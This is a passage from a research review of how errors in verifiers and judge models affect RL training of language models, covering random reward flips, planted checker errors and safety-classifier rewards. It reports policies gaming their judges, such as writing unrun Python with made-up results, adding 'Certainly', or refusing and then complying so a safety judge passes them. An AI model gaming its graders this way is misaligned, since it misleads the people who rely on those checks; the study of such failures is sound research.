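Shen and colleagues reported an even worse outcome for GRPO at moderate noise. During mathematics training, they flipped individual rewards within groups of eight responses. With 10% flipped, standard GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO, their reweighted version. With 20% flipped, standard GRPO showed no meaningful learning in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO continued to improve. They call this a collapse, but it could also be a delay, since 100 steps is short compared with their main experiments, which ran for up to 500.

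### Why the results disagree

The next table puts the studies side by side. Flipping 20% of good and bad verdicts alike corresponds to J = 0.6.

| Study | Algorithm | Policy and task | Unit flipped | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | PPO | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Question | 0.2 | −3.8 points |
| Lv and colleagues | PPO | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Question | 0.4 | Collapse |
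| Plesner and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3 8B, Python | Group | 0.6 | −0.6 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3 8B, Python | Group | 0.2 | −8.4 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3 8B, Python | Response | 0.8 | −2.1 points |
| Rad and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Response | 0.7 | −2.2 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Dr. GRPO | Five small models, mathematics | Response | 0.8 to 0.1 | −0.2 to −30.7 points |
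| Shen and colleagues | GRPO | Mathematics | Response | 0.6 | Flat for 100 steps |

Some of the disagreement arises because similar losses in points can be very different shares of the gain from clean training. Rad and colleagues' policy lost 2.2 points at J = 0.7, more than a quarter of the gain from clean training. Plesner and colleagues' policy lost a similar 2.0 points with 30% of groups flipped, but that was only about 5% of its 40-point gain from clean training.

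The unit of flipping explains some of the remaining differences between results. Experiments that found mild effects at high noise flipped whole questions or groups, while most of those that found severe effects flipped single responses. Plesner and colleagues' comparison at 10% noise supports this explanation because it changes only the unit. The unit can't explain Llama's collapse in Lv and colleagues' experiment, which also flipped whole questions.

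Model family affects robustness to noise, but no family is consistently robust. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen tolerated far more noise than Llama, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points at a noise level that barely affected Llama-3.2-3B. Some apparent sensitivity to noise may be due to unstable training. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Python with clean rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. With noisy rewards, its peak scores ranged from 0.643 to 0.678 and did not decline steadily as noise increased.

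El Mansouri and colleagues probably found such big losses in large part because they trained without clipping. In a 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, they added the usual clipping settings without correcting the rewards, and accuracy rose by about 6 or 7 points at each of three noise levels. Very tight clipping lowered accuracy. The test had no runs without noise, so clipping may improve this policy's training at any noise level, including zero. Either way, an experiment without clipping exaggerates the losses that most developers would see.

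The KL penalty explains little of the loss, because a weak penalty barely lowers the theoretical endpoint. With β = 0.01, even rewards with J = 0.1 would eventually multiply the odds of a good response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The policies that lost 26 and 31 points must have stopped far short of that endpoint.

Training length is a better explanation. Without clipping, Llama-3.2-1B scored between 42% and 51% across the three noise levels after 50 steps, and between 50% and 60% after the full ten passes through the data. The policy was therefore still improving under noisy rewards after step 50. This fits the claim by Rad and colleagues that random errors mainly slow learning. It also suggests that the flat performance over 100 steps in Shen and colleagues' test is weak evidence of how that policy would have performed with more training.

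No study varied all of these factors together, so their relative importance is uncertain. There is good evidence that GRPO can learn from rewards with many random errors, but this evidence doesn't establish what error rate is acceptable for a new policy or task.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a policy could improve even when the rewards contained no information. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families, including Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

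Gains from random rewards make it hard to measure tolerance to noise. If a base model gains 21 points when coin flips decide its rewards, it can also do well with 40% of its rewards flipped, and researchers can learn very little about the judge from that result. They have proposed three main explanations for the gain.

Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. With coin-flip rewards, a response is as likely to receive a positive advantage as an equally large negative one, and without clipping the two cancel on average. Plesner and colleagues work out what remains when clipping is present. They do so for whole groups flipped at 50%, but the same algebra applies to coin flips for single responses. For a given token and size of advantage, it gives

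$$\text{expected objective} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A| \times \text{distance outside the clipping range}$$

where the distance refers to the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Inside the range the objective is flat and nothing pushes the policy either way. Outside it, the gradient pulls the ratio back.

This pull affects common and rare tokens differently. Suppose the range allows changes of 20% in either direction. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can never exceed the upper limit, because even a probability of 1 is a rise of only 11%, but clipping pulls it back up if its probability drops below 0.72. A token with an old probability of 0.1 gets pulled back both above 0.12 and below 0.08. Over many random steps, clipping partly undoes large drops in the probabilities of common tokens but not rises, so the policy drifts towards the outputs it already favors.

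Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing Python code without running it, and its answers are more often correct when it does. Shao and colleagues found that this behavior became more frequent under random rewards, and that the reliable gain disappeared when they removed clipping. A model with less useful habits would change just as much without improving. Consistent with this, Rad and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B policy gained only 0.6 points at J = 0, even with clipping.

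A rival explanation is that the test data were contaminated and random rewards help a model recall answers it already has. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues argued that Qwen2.5 models had already seen many of the test problems. Given the opening part of a MATH-500 problem, the models could often complete the rest of the text. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have memorised, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

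In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Chen and colleagues place more emphasis on the model's strength. They find that clipping under random rewards makes the policy's output more predictable, and they argue that contamination can't account for every gain. Random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it already gets most answers right, so a randomly rewarded response is usually correct.

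These explanations are partly compatible. Clipping can make random rewards move a policy in a consistent direction, and that direction can raise a test score because the model has memorised answers or already has the skill being tested. The main disagreement between the papers is whether the gain would hold on problems the model has never seen.

Whether noisy rewards hurt performance was still disputed in 2026. Zhu and Kang replied to the more optimistic findings with *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which Plesner and colleagues describe as showing that noise does hurt performance. Plesner and colleagues left mathematics out of their own study, partly because earlier results for Qwen models varied so much.

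A developer can check for the effect with a control run that replaces the judge's verdicts with coin flips. Safety training may need this control as much as mathematics training does. If a policy already refuses most harmful requests, the drift caused by clipping would favour refusal, and the rate of harmful responses could fall even if the judge's verdicts contained no information about harm. Nobody has shown this in a safety experiment, but without the control, a developer could credit the judge for an improvement it didn't cause.

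### Random flips and the errors of real judges

All of these studies train on tasks with a definite right answer, mainly mathematics and code. Many of the policies also failed often at the start, so groups with both good and bad responses were common. A safety policy may start with only a few harmful responses in a hundred, so nearly all of its responses are harmless ones that a judge could wrongly flag. The studies provide little evidence about training under those conditions.

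Random flips also give the policy nothing to exploit. Plesner and colleagues redraw theirs every time a prompt appears, and they point out that this doesn't model a verifier with persistent errors. A real judge tends to make the same mistake on similar responses. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of prompts but always reverses its verdicts on the other 5%, perhaps because they are in a language it handles poorly. Its overall error rate is 5%, and randomly flipping whole groups at that rate lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' policy by less than a point. But on the prompts this judge gets wrong, J is −1, and every update that contains a signal makes the policy more harmful.

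## Experiments with errors that depend on the response

A policy can make a real judge err more often by writing more of the responses that the judge gets wrong, whereas random flips occur at the same rate whatever the policy writes. So any tolerance for errors that researchers measured with random flips doesn't apply to a real judge.

Suppose a GRPO group contains four wrong attempts at a sum, but the checker accepts the one that contains a certain word. That attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so everything in the accepted attempt becomes more likely, including the word. If the error were random, it would favor different responses each time and the effects would average out, but this error rewards the same word every time. Once all four attempts contain the word, they all get a reward of 1 and the group provides no training signal.

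### Arithmetic with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker that was otherwise always right. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps using DAPO with groups of four responses, and tracked each policy's true accuracy throughout against an exact answer key. The table gives the chance that a single response to a new problem is correct (pass@1).

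| What the checker got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained policy) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
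| Accepted any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as in earlier experiments, but the delay could still lower final performance. With half of its right answers rejected, OLMo finished 13.5 points behind the run without errors.

Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because the policies learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The false-negative rate started close to 100%, so J was close to zero, but both policies still improved. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write English that the language detector misclassified. A policy can improve this way only if it can find correct answers that the checker accepts. If a checker rejected every answer in some subject, the policy could learn nothing from it about that subject.

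Systematic false positives did far more harm. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then received a reward of 1, and accuracy levelled off well below that of the clean run. Accuracy reached a similar plateau when the word "Certainly" triggered false positives, and the policies added the word to the start of mostly sound solutions.

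The word "python" caused a collapse in which the policies learned to write Python-like code that nobody ran, followed by a made-up result. Qwen ended at 0.6%, compared with 20.6% before training and 85.6% after clean training.

The same patterns appeared with three random seeds, with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo and, with one small exception, under two other training algorithms. However, the untrained Qwen policy scored 53.3% when Egashira and colleagues sampled from it at a lower temperature, which makes its most likely words appear more often. Some of the gain at the plateaus, such as the rise from 20.6% to 64.3%, may therefore come from less random output rather than better arithmetic.

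### Which errors a policy learns to exploit

According to Egashira and colleagues, the outcome depends mainly on how often the policy already produces the trigger and on whether responses with the trigger tend to be right. They measure the second factor with what they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response $y$. If the measure is positive, responses with the trigger are right more often than the other responses to the same problem. The measure doesn't include the false reward given for the trigger.

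To test this account, they picked about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained OLMo policy's responses. They then trained a separate policy for each phrase, using a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase. The next table gives four examples.

| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
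| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first phrase came from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions over and over instead of answering. The second phrase was also associated with wrong answers but was rarer. The policy learned to solve the problems without it, so the error did almost no damage. The last two phrases were associated with right answers. Training made both these phrases and correct solutions more common until nearly every response earned the reward, and accuracy stopped improving.

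J and the error rate predict final accuracy poorly here. Even if every response with the first phrase was wrong, the checker initially accepted only about 15% of wrong answers, so J was about 0.85 or higher. Yet OLMo ended with an accuracy of 2% under that checker, compared with 80% or more under random errors with J = 0.5. The third phrase gave almost the same initial J as the first, but a final accuracy of 68%.

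A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted approximate answers and made it accept only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. When the checker accepts errors in both directions, the right answer is still in the middle of the accepted range. Accepting errors in only one direction probably teaches the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

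The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger earns a reward. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the error.

A comparison of average rewards would explain this. If responses containing "python" are nearly always wrong, their average reward is about 0.8 when the trigger works 80% of the time. Ordinary attempts have an average reward equal to the policy's success rate, which starts near 0.2 and can rise above 0.8. The trigger therefore gives a higher average reward only until the policy's success rate reaches about 0.8. If the trigger always works, ordinary attempts can never do better. By the same reasoning, a judge that makes a given mistake every time is more dangerous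 than one that makes it occasionally.

A checker's error affects training only if the policy produces responses that trigger it, so the same checker can be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so its accuracy rose almost as it would have with a perfect checker. But when the checker accepted approximate answers, this policy's accuracy collapsed at nearly every tolerance, whereas in the main experiments accuracy only plateaued.

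Using the answer key for one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then gave every response the same reward, so only the steps with the answer key still trained the policy.

Every phrase in these experiments appeared in at least 5% of initial responses, so the results provide little evidence about a trigger that a policy produces once in 10,000 responses. Calculating conditional advantage requires knowing which responses are truly good, and a developer who relies on a judge can know this only for a sample.

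### Labels taken from the model's own mistakes

Errors can also come from the answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems whose labels were the model's own wrong answers. They took the labels from Shao and colleagues' study of spurious rewards, which had reported that training on them reduced accuracy fairly little. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the labels were actually correct or not reliably wrong, and removed those.

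With the remaining labels, the damage grew steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. Average accuracy on competition problems fell by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Training only on wrong labels was no better than rewarding the policy for putting any answer in the required box.

The model's own mistakes are especially harmful as labels because the policy already tends to produce them. During training, the policy earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. Its output also became predictable more quickly. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the policy trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

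J is still useful here only if we calculate it separately for each problem. On a problem with a wrong label, every right answer gets a reward of 0, so the false-negative rate is 100%. If half of the policy's wrong answers match the label, the false-positive rate is 50% and J is −0.5.

A high average can mask these errors, as with the judge that always reverses its verdicts on a few prompts. If a tenth of the problems are like this and the rest have correct labels, the average J is 0.85, but further training reinforces the wrong answer on that tenth.

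Noise corrections don't help because they can't identify the wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tested Dr. GRPO, DAPO, two other algorithms and the forward correction by Cai and colleagues, which they gave the true noise rate. With half of the labels wrong, every method finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO with the same wrong labels. The forward correction in effect subtracts a constant from every reward, which leaves the wrong answer just as far ahead of the right one.

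A second experiment used human errors. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original version, and the forward correction again gave no consistent benefit. This is good evidence that real labelling errors hurt large models too, although an error rate of 62% is unusually high.

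### How the optimistic and pessimistic findings fit together

*Noisy Data is Destructive* and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* report similar losses at low noise, despite their contrasting titles. Zhu and Kang's policy lost 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong. Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B lost about two points or less at the same rate of random flips. The tasks and models differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but neither study found a severe loss at that error rate.

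The studies differ more in whether the errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so a mistake in one step was usually followed by correct rewards in later steps, and more training can make up for it. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were the same every time, so more training cannot make up for them.

In their synthesis, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger, such as wrong labels, either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage. Within each type, a higher error rate still does more harm.

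The evidence for this account is uneven. The division into random and systematic errors comes from the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, and of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. There are also exceptions, such as the Llama policy that collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for a random 30% of questions. Still, the arithmetic experiments support the main claim directly, because only the checker's errors changed and the same policy's final accuracy ranged from 2% to 93%.

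### Real judges as rewards for code and mathematics

The strongest case for choosing a judge by its accuracy comes from experiments that train policies on real judges. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their Python experiment with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass them. They ran the experiment once with each of two Qwen3 judges, which had 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

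With the 30B judge, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for training on the tests themselves. With the 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising, a pattern typical of reward hacking. With random flips instead, the policy's average peak score was 0.817 when 40% of groups were flipped and 0.599 when 50% were.

Both judges accepted more than 90% of the working programs, so the difference seems to lie in how many broken programs they accepted. The 4B judge had lower precision, which is the share of accepted programs that work. But precision also depends on how often the policy's programs work. A judge that accepts 95% of working programs and 30% of broken ones has a precision of 97% when nine programs in ten work, and 76% when half of them do. Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on programs written by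 the policy it had trained, so the 4B judge may look less precise partly because its policy was worse. They say the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap.

The VerifyBench results described earlier support the same conclusion, since only the more accurate judges improved the policy. The cut-offs (81% for harm, 92% for improvement) may not apply elsewhere, because a judge's accuracy depends on how hard the test is. Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose models lose about 20 points on VerifyBench's hard items, while the best systems lose 8.

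### How deeply policies fool their judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of judges. It tests 12 pairings of eight judges with two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer, and the reward was based on the probability the judge assigned to the solution being correct.

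Before training, Wang measured each judge's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The solutions came from the policy that the judge was about to train, so the AUC measured on-policy accuracy.

The depth of hacking compares the judge's false-positive rate late in training with its initial rate. It is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong solution by then. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training.

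| Judge | Initial AUC | Depth of hacking | Solutions accepted, before and after | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
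| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 9% |

Training with the more accurate judges harmed the policy less. For these seven judges, we calculate a rank correlation of 0.93 between AUC and the share of problems that the policy solved after training. Across all 12 pairs of judge and policy, Wang reports a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the depth of hacking, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs share judges and policies.

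More accurate judges did less damage but didn't produce much learning. No judge raised either policy's accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points on average, and Wang could not distinguish gains of that size from chance. Training with the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were at least partly responsible for its lack of progress. Even the answer key gave the smaller policy no detectable gain, perhaps because the runs were too short.

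A modest difference in AUC can also accompany a large difference in hacking. The Llama and OLMo judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.842 and 0.829, but their hacking depths were 0.67 and 0.85. Most of the wrong solutions that fooled the judges were fluent but had a faulty set-up or an arithmetic slip. AUC is an average taken before training, so it doesn't measure how easily a policy will learn to produce more of these solutions.

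Wang designed the study to test whether hacking depends on the judge itself or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Two comparisons planned in advance suggest that it depends on the judge itself. In one, the pair with the larger capability gap reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, although a larger gap should have protected the judge. But 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study can't show what happens when a policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

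In a side result, Wang compared 11 measures taken before training on the first eight pairs. The share of within-group score variance unrelated to correctness had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the depth of hacking, compared with 0.76 for AUC (with its sign reversed). This fits the earlier argument that variance helps only to the extent that it tracks quality. The result is tentative because it comes from screening many measures on few pairs, and it failed a check that left out the Llama judge. A different measure passed that check but did no better than AUC when Wang tested both on three new judges.

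The study covers one task, with policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters and two to four runs per pair. Its single human author directed the work and checked the results, and an AI model ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript. An independent replication would therefore be valuable.

These results also apply only to general-purpose models that Wang prompted to act as judges. Judges trained for the task can behave differently. Egashira and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which model-based judges were more accurate than rule-based checkers on a fixed dataset but trained worse policies because they were easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi add that the exploited judge had been finetuned to check answers and its rewards diverged from the policy's true performance only after about 450 steps. In other experiments they review, policies ended up producing near-empty outputs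 that a judge approved.

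## Experiments with safety judges as the training reward

Safety training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model that already refuses most harmful requests, so most groups contain eight refusals with the same score. The policy can learn only from groups that contain both refusals and compliant responses. Such a group may contain only one harmful response, in which case it provides a signal only if the judge scores that response differently from the refusals.

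Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group of G responses contains both safe and harmful ones:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Here p is the probability that the policy responds harmfully to the prompt. At p = 1%, only 8% of groups of eight are mixed. The share rises to 15% for groups of 16 and 47% for groups of 64, but the computation required grows in proportion to group size.

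The formula gives the same figures at p = 99%, when the policy still has almost everything to learn about the prompt but GRPO barely helps it learn.

### One judge, two forms of reward

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the form of a safety reward affects training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps using standard GRPO with groups of eight responses, a weak KL penalty and two random seeds per setting. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were general instructions. On the borderline and general prompts, the reward was one minus the judge's probability that the response was a refusal.

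The experiments compared six set-ups. In the basic one, the reward on harmful prompts is one minus Jev's probability of harm. The second gives a reward of 1 if that probability is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The third sends responses to GPT-4o mini when Jev is less than 93% confident, and the fourth uses GPT-4o mini to give a yes/no verdict on every response to a harmful prompt. The fifth adds a helpfulness score on the other prompts, and the sixth replaces Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier.

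The table gives the Llama results for both seeds. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and the figures are the share of 300 requests for which the policy produced harmful content. We calculated the last column, which averages both seeds over three checkpoints.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Groups without signal | HarmBench, step 300 | HarmBench, average of steps 100, 200 and 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
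| (Untrained policy) | | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Jev, probability | 75%, 70% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 7.3% |
| Jev, yes/no | 92%, 92% | 16.3%, 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Jev, with GPT-4o mini for uncertain cases | 74%, 77% | 2.3%, 9.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, yes/no | 88%, 87% | 6.0%, 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Jev, probability, with helpfulness score | 75%, 67% | 1.7%, 3.3% | 4.5% |
| WildGuard, probability | 72%, 74% | 4.0%, 6.3% | 14.4% |

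Jev's probability and yes/no verdict differ only in the form of the reward. At step 300, the policy trained on the probability did far better in the first seed but only 1.4 points better in the second, a difference of four requests. It also did better at all six earlier checkpoints, which strengthens the case for the probability. But checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so these results are closer to two observations than to six.

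A yes/no reward can still train a fairly safe policy. With GPT-4o mini's verdicts as the reward, the two Llama runs ended at 6.0% and 7.7%, although one had reached 73% at step 100. Lee and colleagues could not identify the cause of such collapses. They also note that results often vary more between checkpoints of the same run than between reward conditions at a single checkpoint, so two seeds are too few to rank the six set-ups.

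Qwen scored 24.0% on HarmBench before training. It ended at 5.3% and 4.7% when the reward was Jev's probability, and at 17.0% and 19.7% when the reward was GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdict. The difference is in the same direction as in the Llama result, but the judge changed along with the form of the reward, because no Qwen run used Jev's yes/no verdicts.

### Why the probability may have worked better

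Higher reward variance can't explain why the probability reward worked better than the yes/no reward. In the first 50 steps on Llama, groups with a signal had an average standard deviation of about 0.41 under the yes/no reward and 0.06 under the probability reward. Even if we count the groups without a signal as zeros, we estimate that the average variance was roughly ten times higher under the yes/no reward, so a developer who chose by raw variance would have picked the worse reward.

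Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the size of the gap between two scores hardly matters. Training depends instead on how many groups have a gap and whether the better response gets the higher score. The probability reward gave a signal in 25–30% of harmful-prompt groups, compared with 8% for the yes/no reward. This difference is the most likely explanation for the probability reward's better result, although no run varied the share of groups with a signal independently of the reward's form.

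Suppose the judge assigns a 1% probability of harm to each of seven refusals in a group and 40% to the one harmful response. The yes/no reward gives all eight a 1, so the group provides no training signal. If the reward is instead the probability that a response is safe, the refusals score 0.99 and the harmful response scores 0.60. The harmful response then gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would get if the judge had put its probability of harm at 100%, or at only 5%. GRPO can therefore penalise a response that the judge rates as almost certainly safe, as long as the refusals in the same group score slightly higher.

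With the yes/no reward, much of the harm was also in groups that gave no training signal. To measure harm independently of the reward, Lee and colleagues scored every response with Qwen3Guard, an open classifier from Alibaba. In one run with the yes/no reward, Qwen3Guard labelled 17% of the responses to harmful prompts unsafe in the first 50 steps and about 17% in the second half of training. Only 8% of the groups had a signal, so they can account for at most 8 of those 17 percentage points. By this rough calculation, at least half of the harm was in groups where all eight responses got the same score, either because Jev flagged all of them or because it passed the harmful ones. Using a probability as the reward can still give the least harmful response in such a group the highest score.

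If this explanation is right, the result depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the yes/no reward might outperform the probability reward because its gaps are larger. Lee and colleagues tested only standard GRPO. They also compared only a yes/no reward and a full probability, so it's unclear whether a reward with three or five levels would work as well as the probability.

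The drift that clipping can cause under random rewards probably did not affect these results. Lee and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the policy being updated was still the one that had generated the responses, and clipping had no effect.

### Harm that the judge passed with confidence

On human-labelled responses from the WildGuardTest dataset, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses with at least 93% confidence, but it never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence. Having no confident false alarms is valuable for a policy that mostly refuses, but the misses are a risk if they share a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

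Other judges miss many of the same responses. Lee and colleagues adjusted the confidence thresholds of two open classifiers so that each classifier treated the same number of responses as uncertain as Jev did. Llama Guard 3 then confidently passed 15 of Jev's 30 misses, and WildGuard passed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, the two would share about three. Two judges of a stronger type, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of ten responses that Jev had confidently passed during training and that human annotators labelled harmful.

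To see whether training made the problem worse, Lee and colleagues tracked "passed harm", the share of responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe but Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. The table compares Llama's passed harm in the first 50 training steps and in steps 150–299.

| Reward | Passed harm, first seed | Passed harm, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 1.5% → 0.5% | 1.7% → 1.3% |
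| Jev, yes/no | 2.4% → 3.9% | 2.0% → 3.7% |

Passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, including three with other optimisation settings, and the fall was statistically significant in seven of the 11. Passed harm rose significantly in both runs with the yes/no reward. Both of those policies still finished with lower attack success on HarmBench than the untrained policy, so HarmBench alone would not have revealed the increase.

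A tie between refusals and harmful responses that Jev passes would explain the difference. Under the yes/no reward, both get the same score, so training doesn't favor the refusal. If the group also contains a response that Jev flags, training makes the harmful response that passed more likely. Under the probability reward, a refusal usually scores at least slightly higher than a harmful response that Jev passes.

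During training on the probability, harm that Jev missed fell more slowly than harm it could detect, so the share of remaining harm that Jev confidently passed generally rose. In the second seed on Llama, that share rose from 13% to 32%, even though the total amount of such harm fell.

Under the yes/no reward, passed harm rose significantly only on medical and mental-health prompts, by 5.2 and 6.7 points. On the remaining prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern after seeing the results. With a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, the change on the health prompts was not significant, although passed harm still rose overall in both yes/no runs.

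### What people thought of the passed responses

A human audit casts doubt on how much of this passed harm was real. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of these 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Passed harm, as tracked during training, counts only responses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. The 60 included 18 of these, and the final human label was "harmful" for two (11.1%).

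The two annotators often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When they did, one designated annotator's label was final. If a harmful label from either annotator counts, the share of the 60 responses labelled harmful rises from 13.3% to 33.3%. The annotators never agreed that a confidently passed response was harmful. Many of these responses may be borderline cases that people disagree about, in which case no judge could reliably label them correctly.

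The audit didn't include the runs with the yes/no reward. If the 11.1% figure applied there too, an increase of 1.5–1.7 points in passed harm would correspond to about 0.2 points of harm by human standards. But the figure may not apply, because a policy that shifts toward harmful responses the judge misses might produce worse responses than one that doesn't. The finding that the yes/no reward increased passed harm therefore rests on two reference judges, and humans haven't confirmed it.

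### Replacing Jev with WildGuard

Some judges can still be exploited when the reward is a probability. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama on WildGuard's probabilities, attack success on HarmBench ended low, at 4.0% and 6.3%. The share of responses to training prompts that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful fell from 9–10% to about half a percent.

The second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave less favourable results. By its labels, the harm that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one seed, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Of the 310 late responses behind the increase, most opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, and Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe. Scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how useful a response is to someone with harmful intent, also worsened, from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and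 0.031 after.

WildGuard's mistake on responses that refuse and then comply looks like an exploitable error similar to those planted in the arithmetic experiments. A developer who monitored training with Qwen3Guard alone would have missed it, because Qwen3Guard makes much the same mistake. The human audit didn't cover these runs, so the evidence is one significant increase measured by one reference judge, supported by the benchmark.

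### Refusals and lost helpfulness

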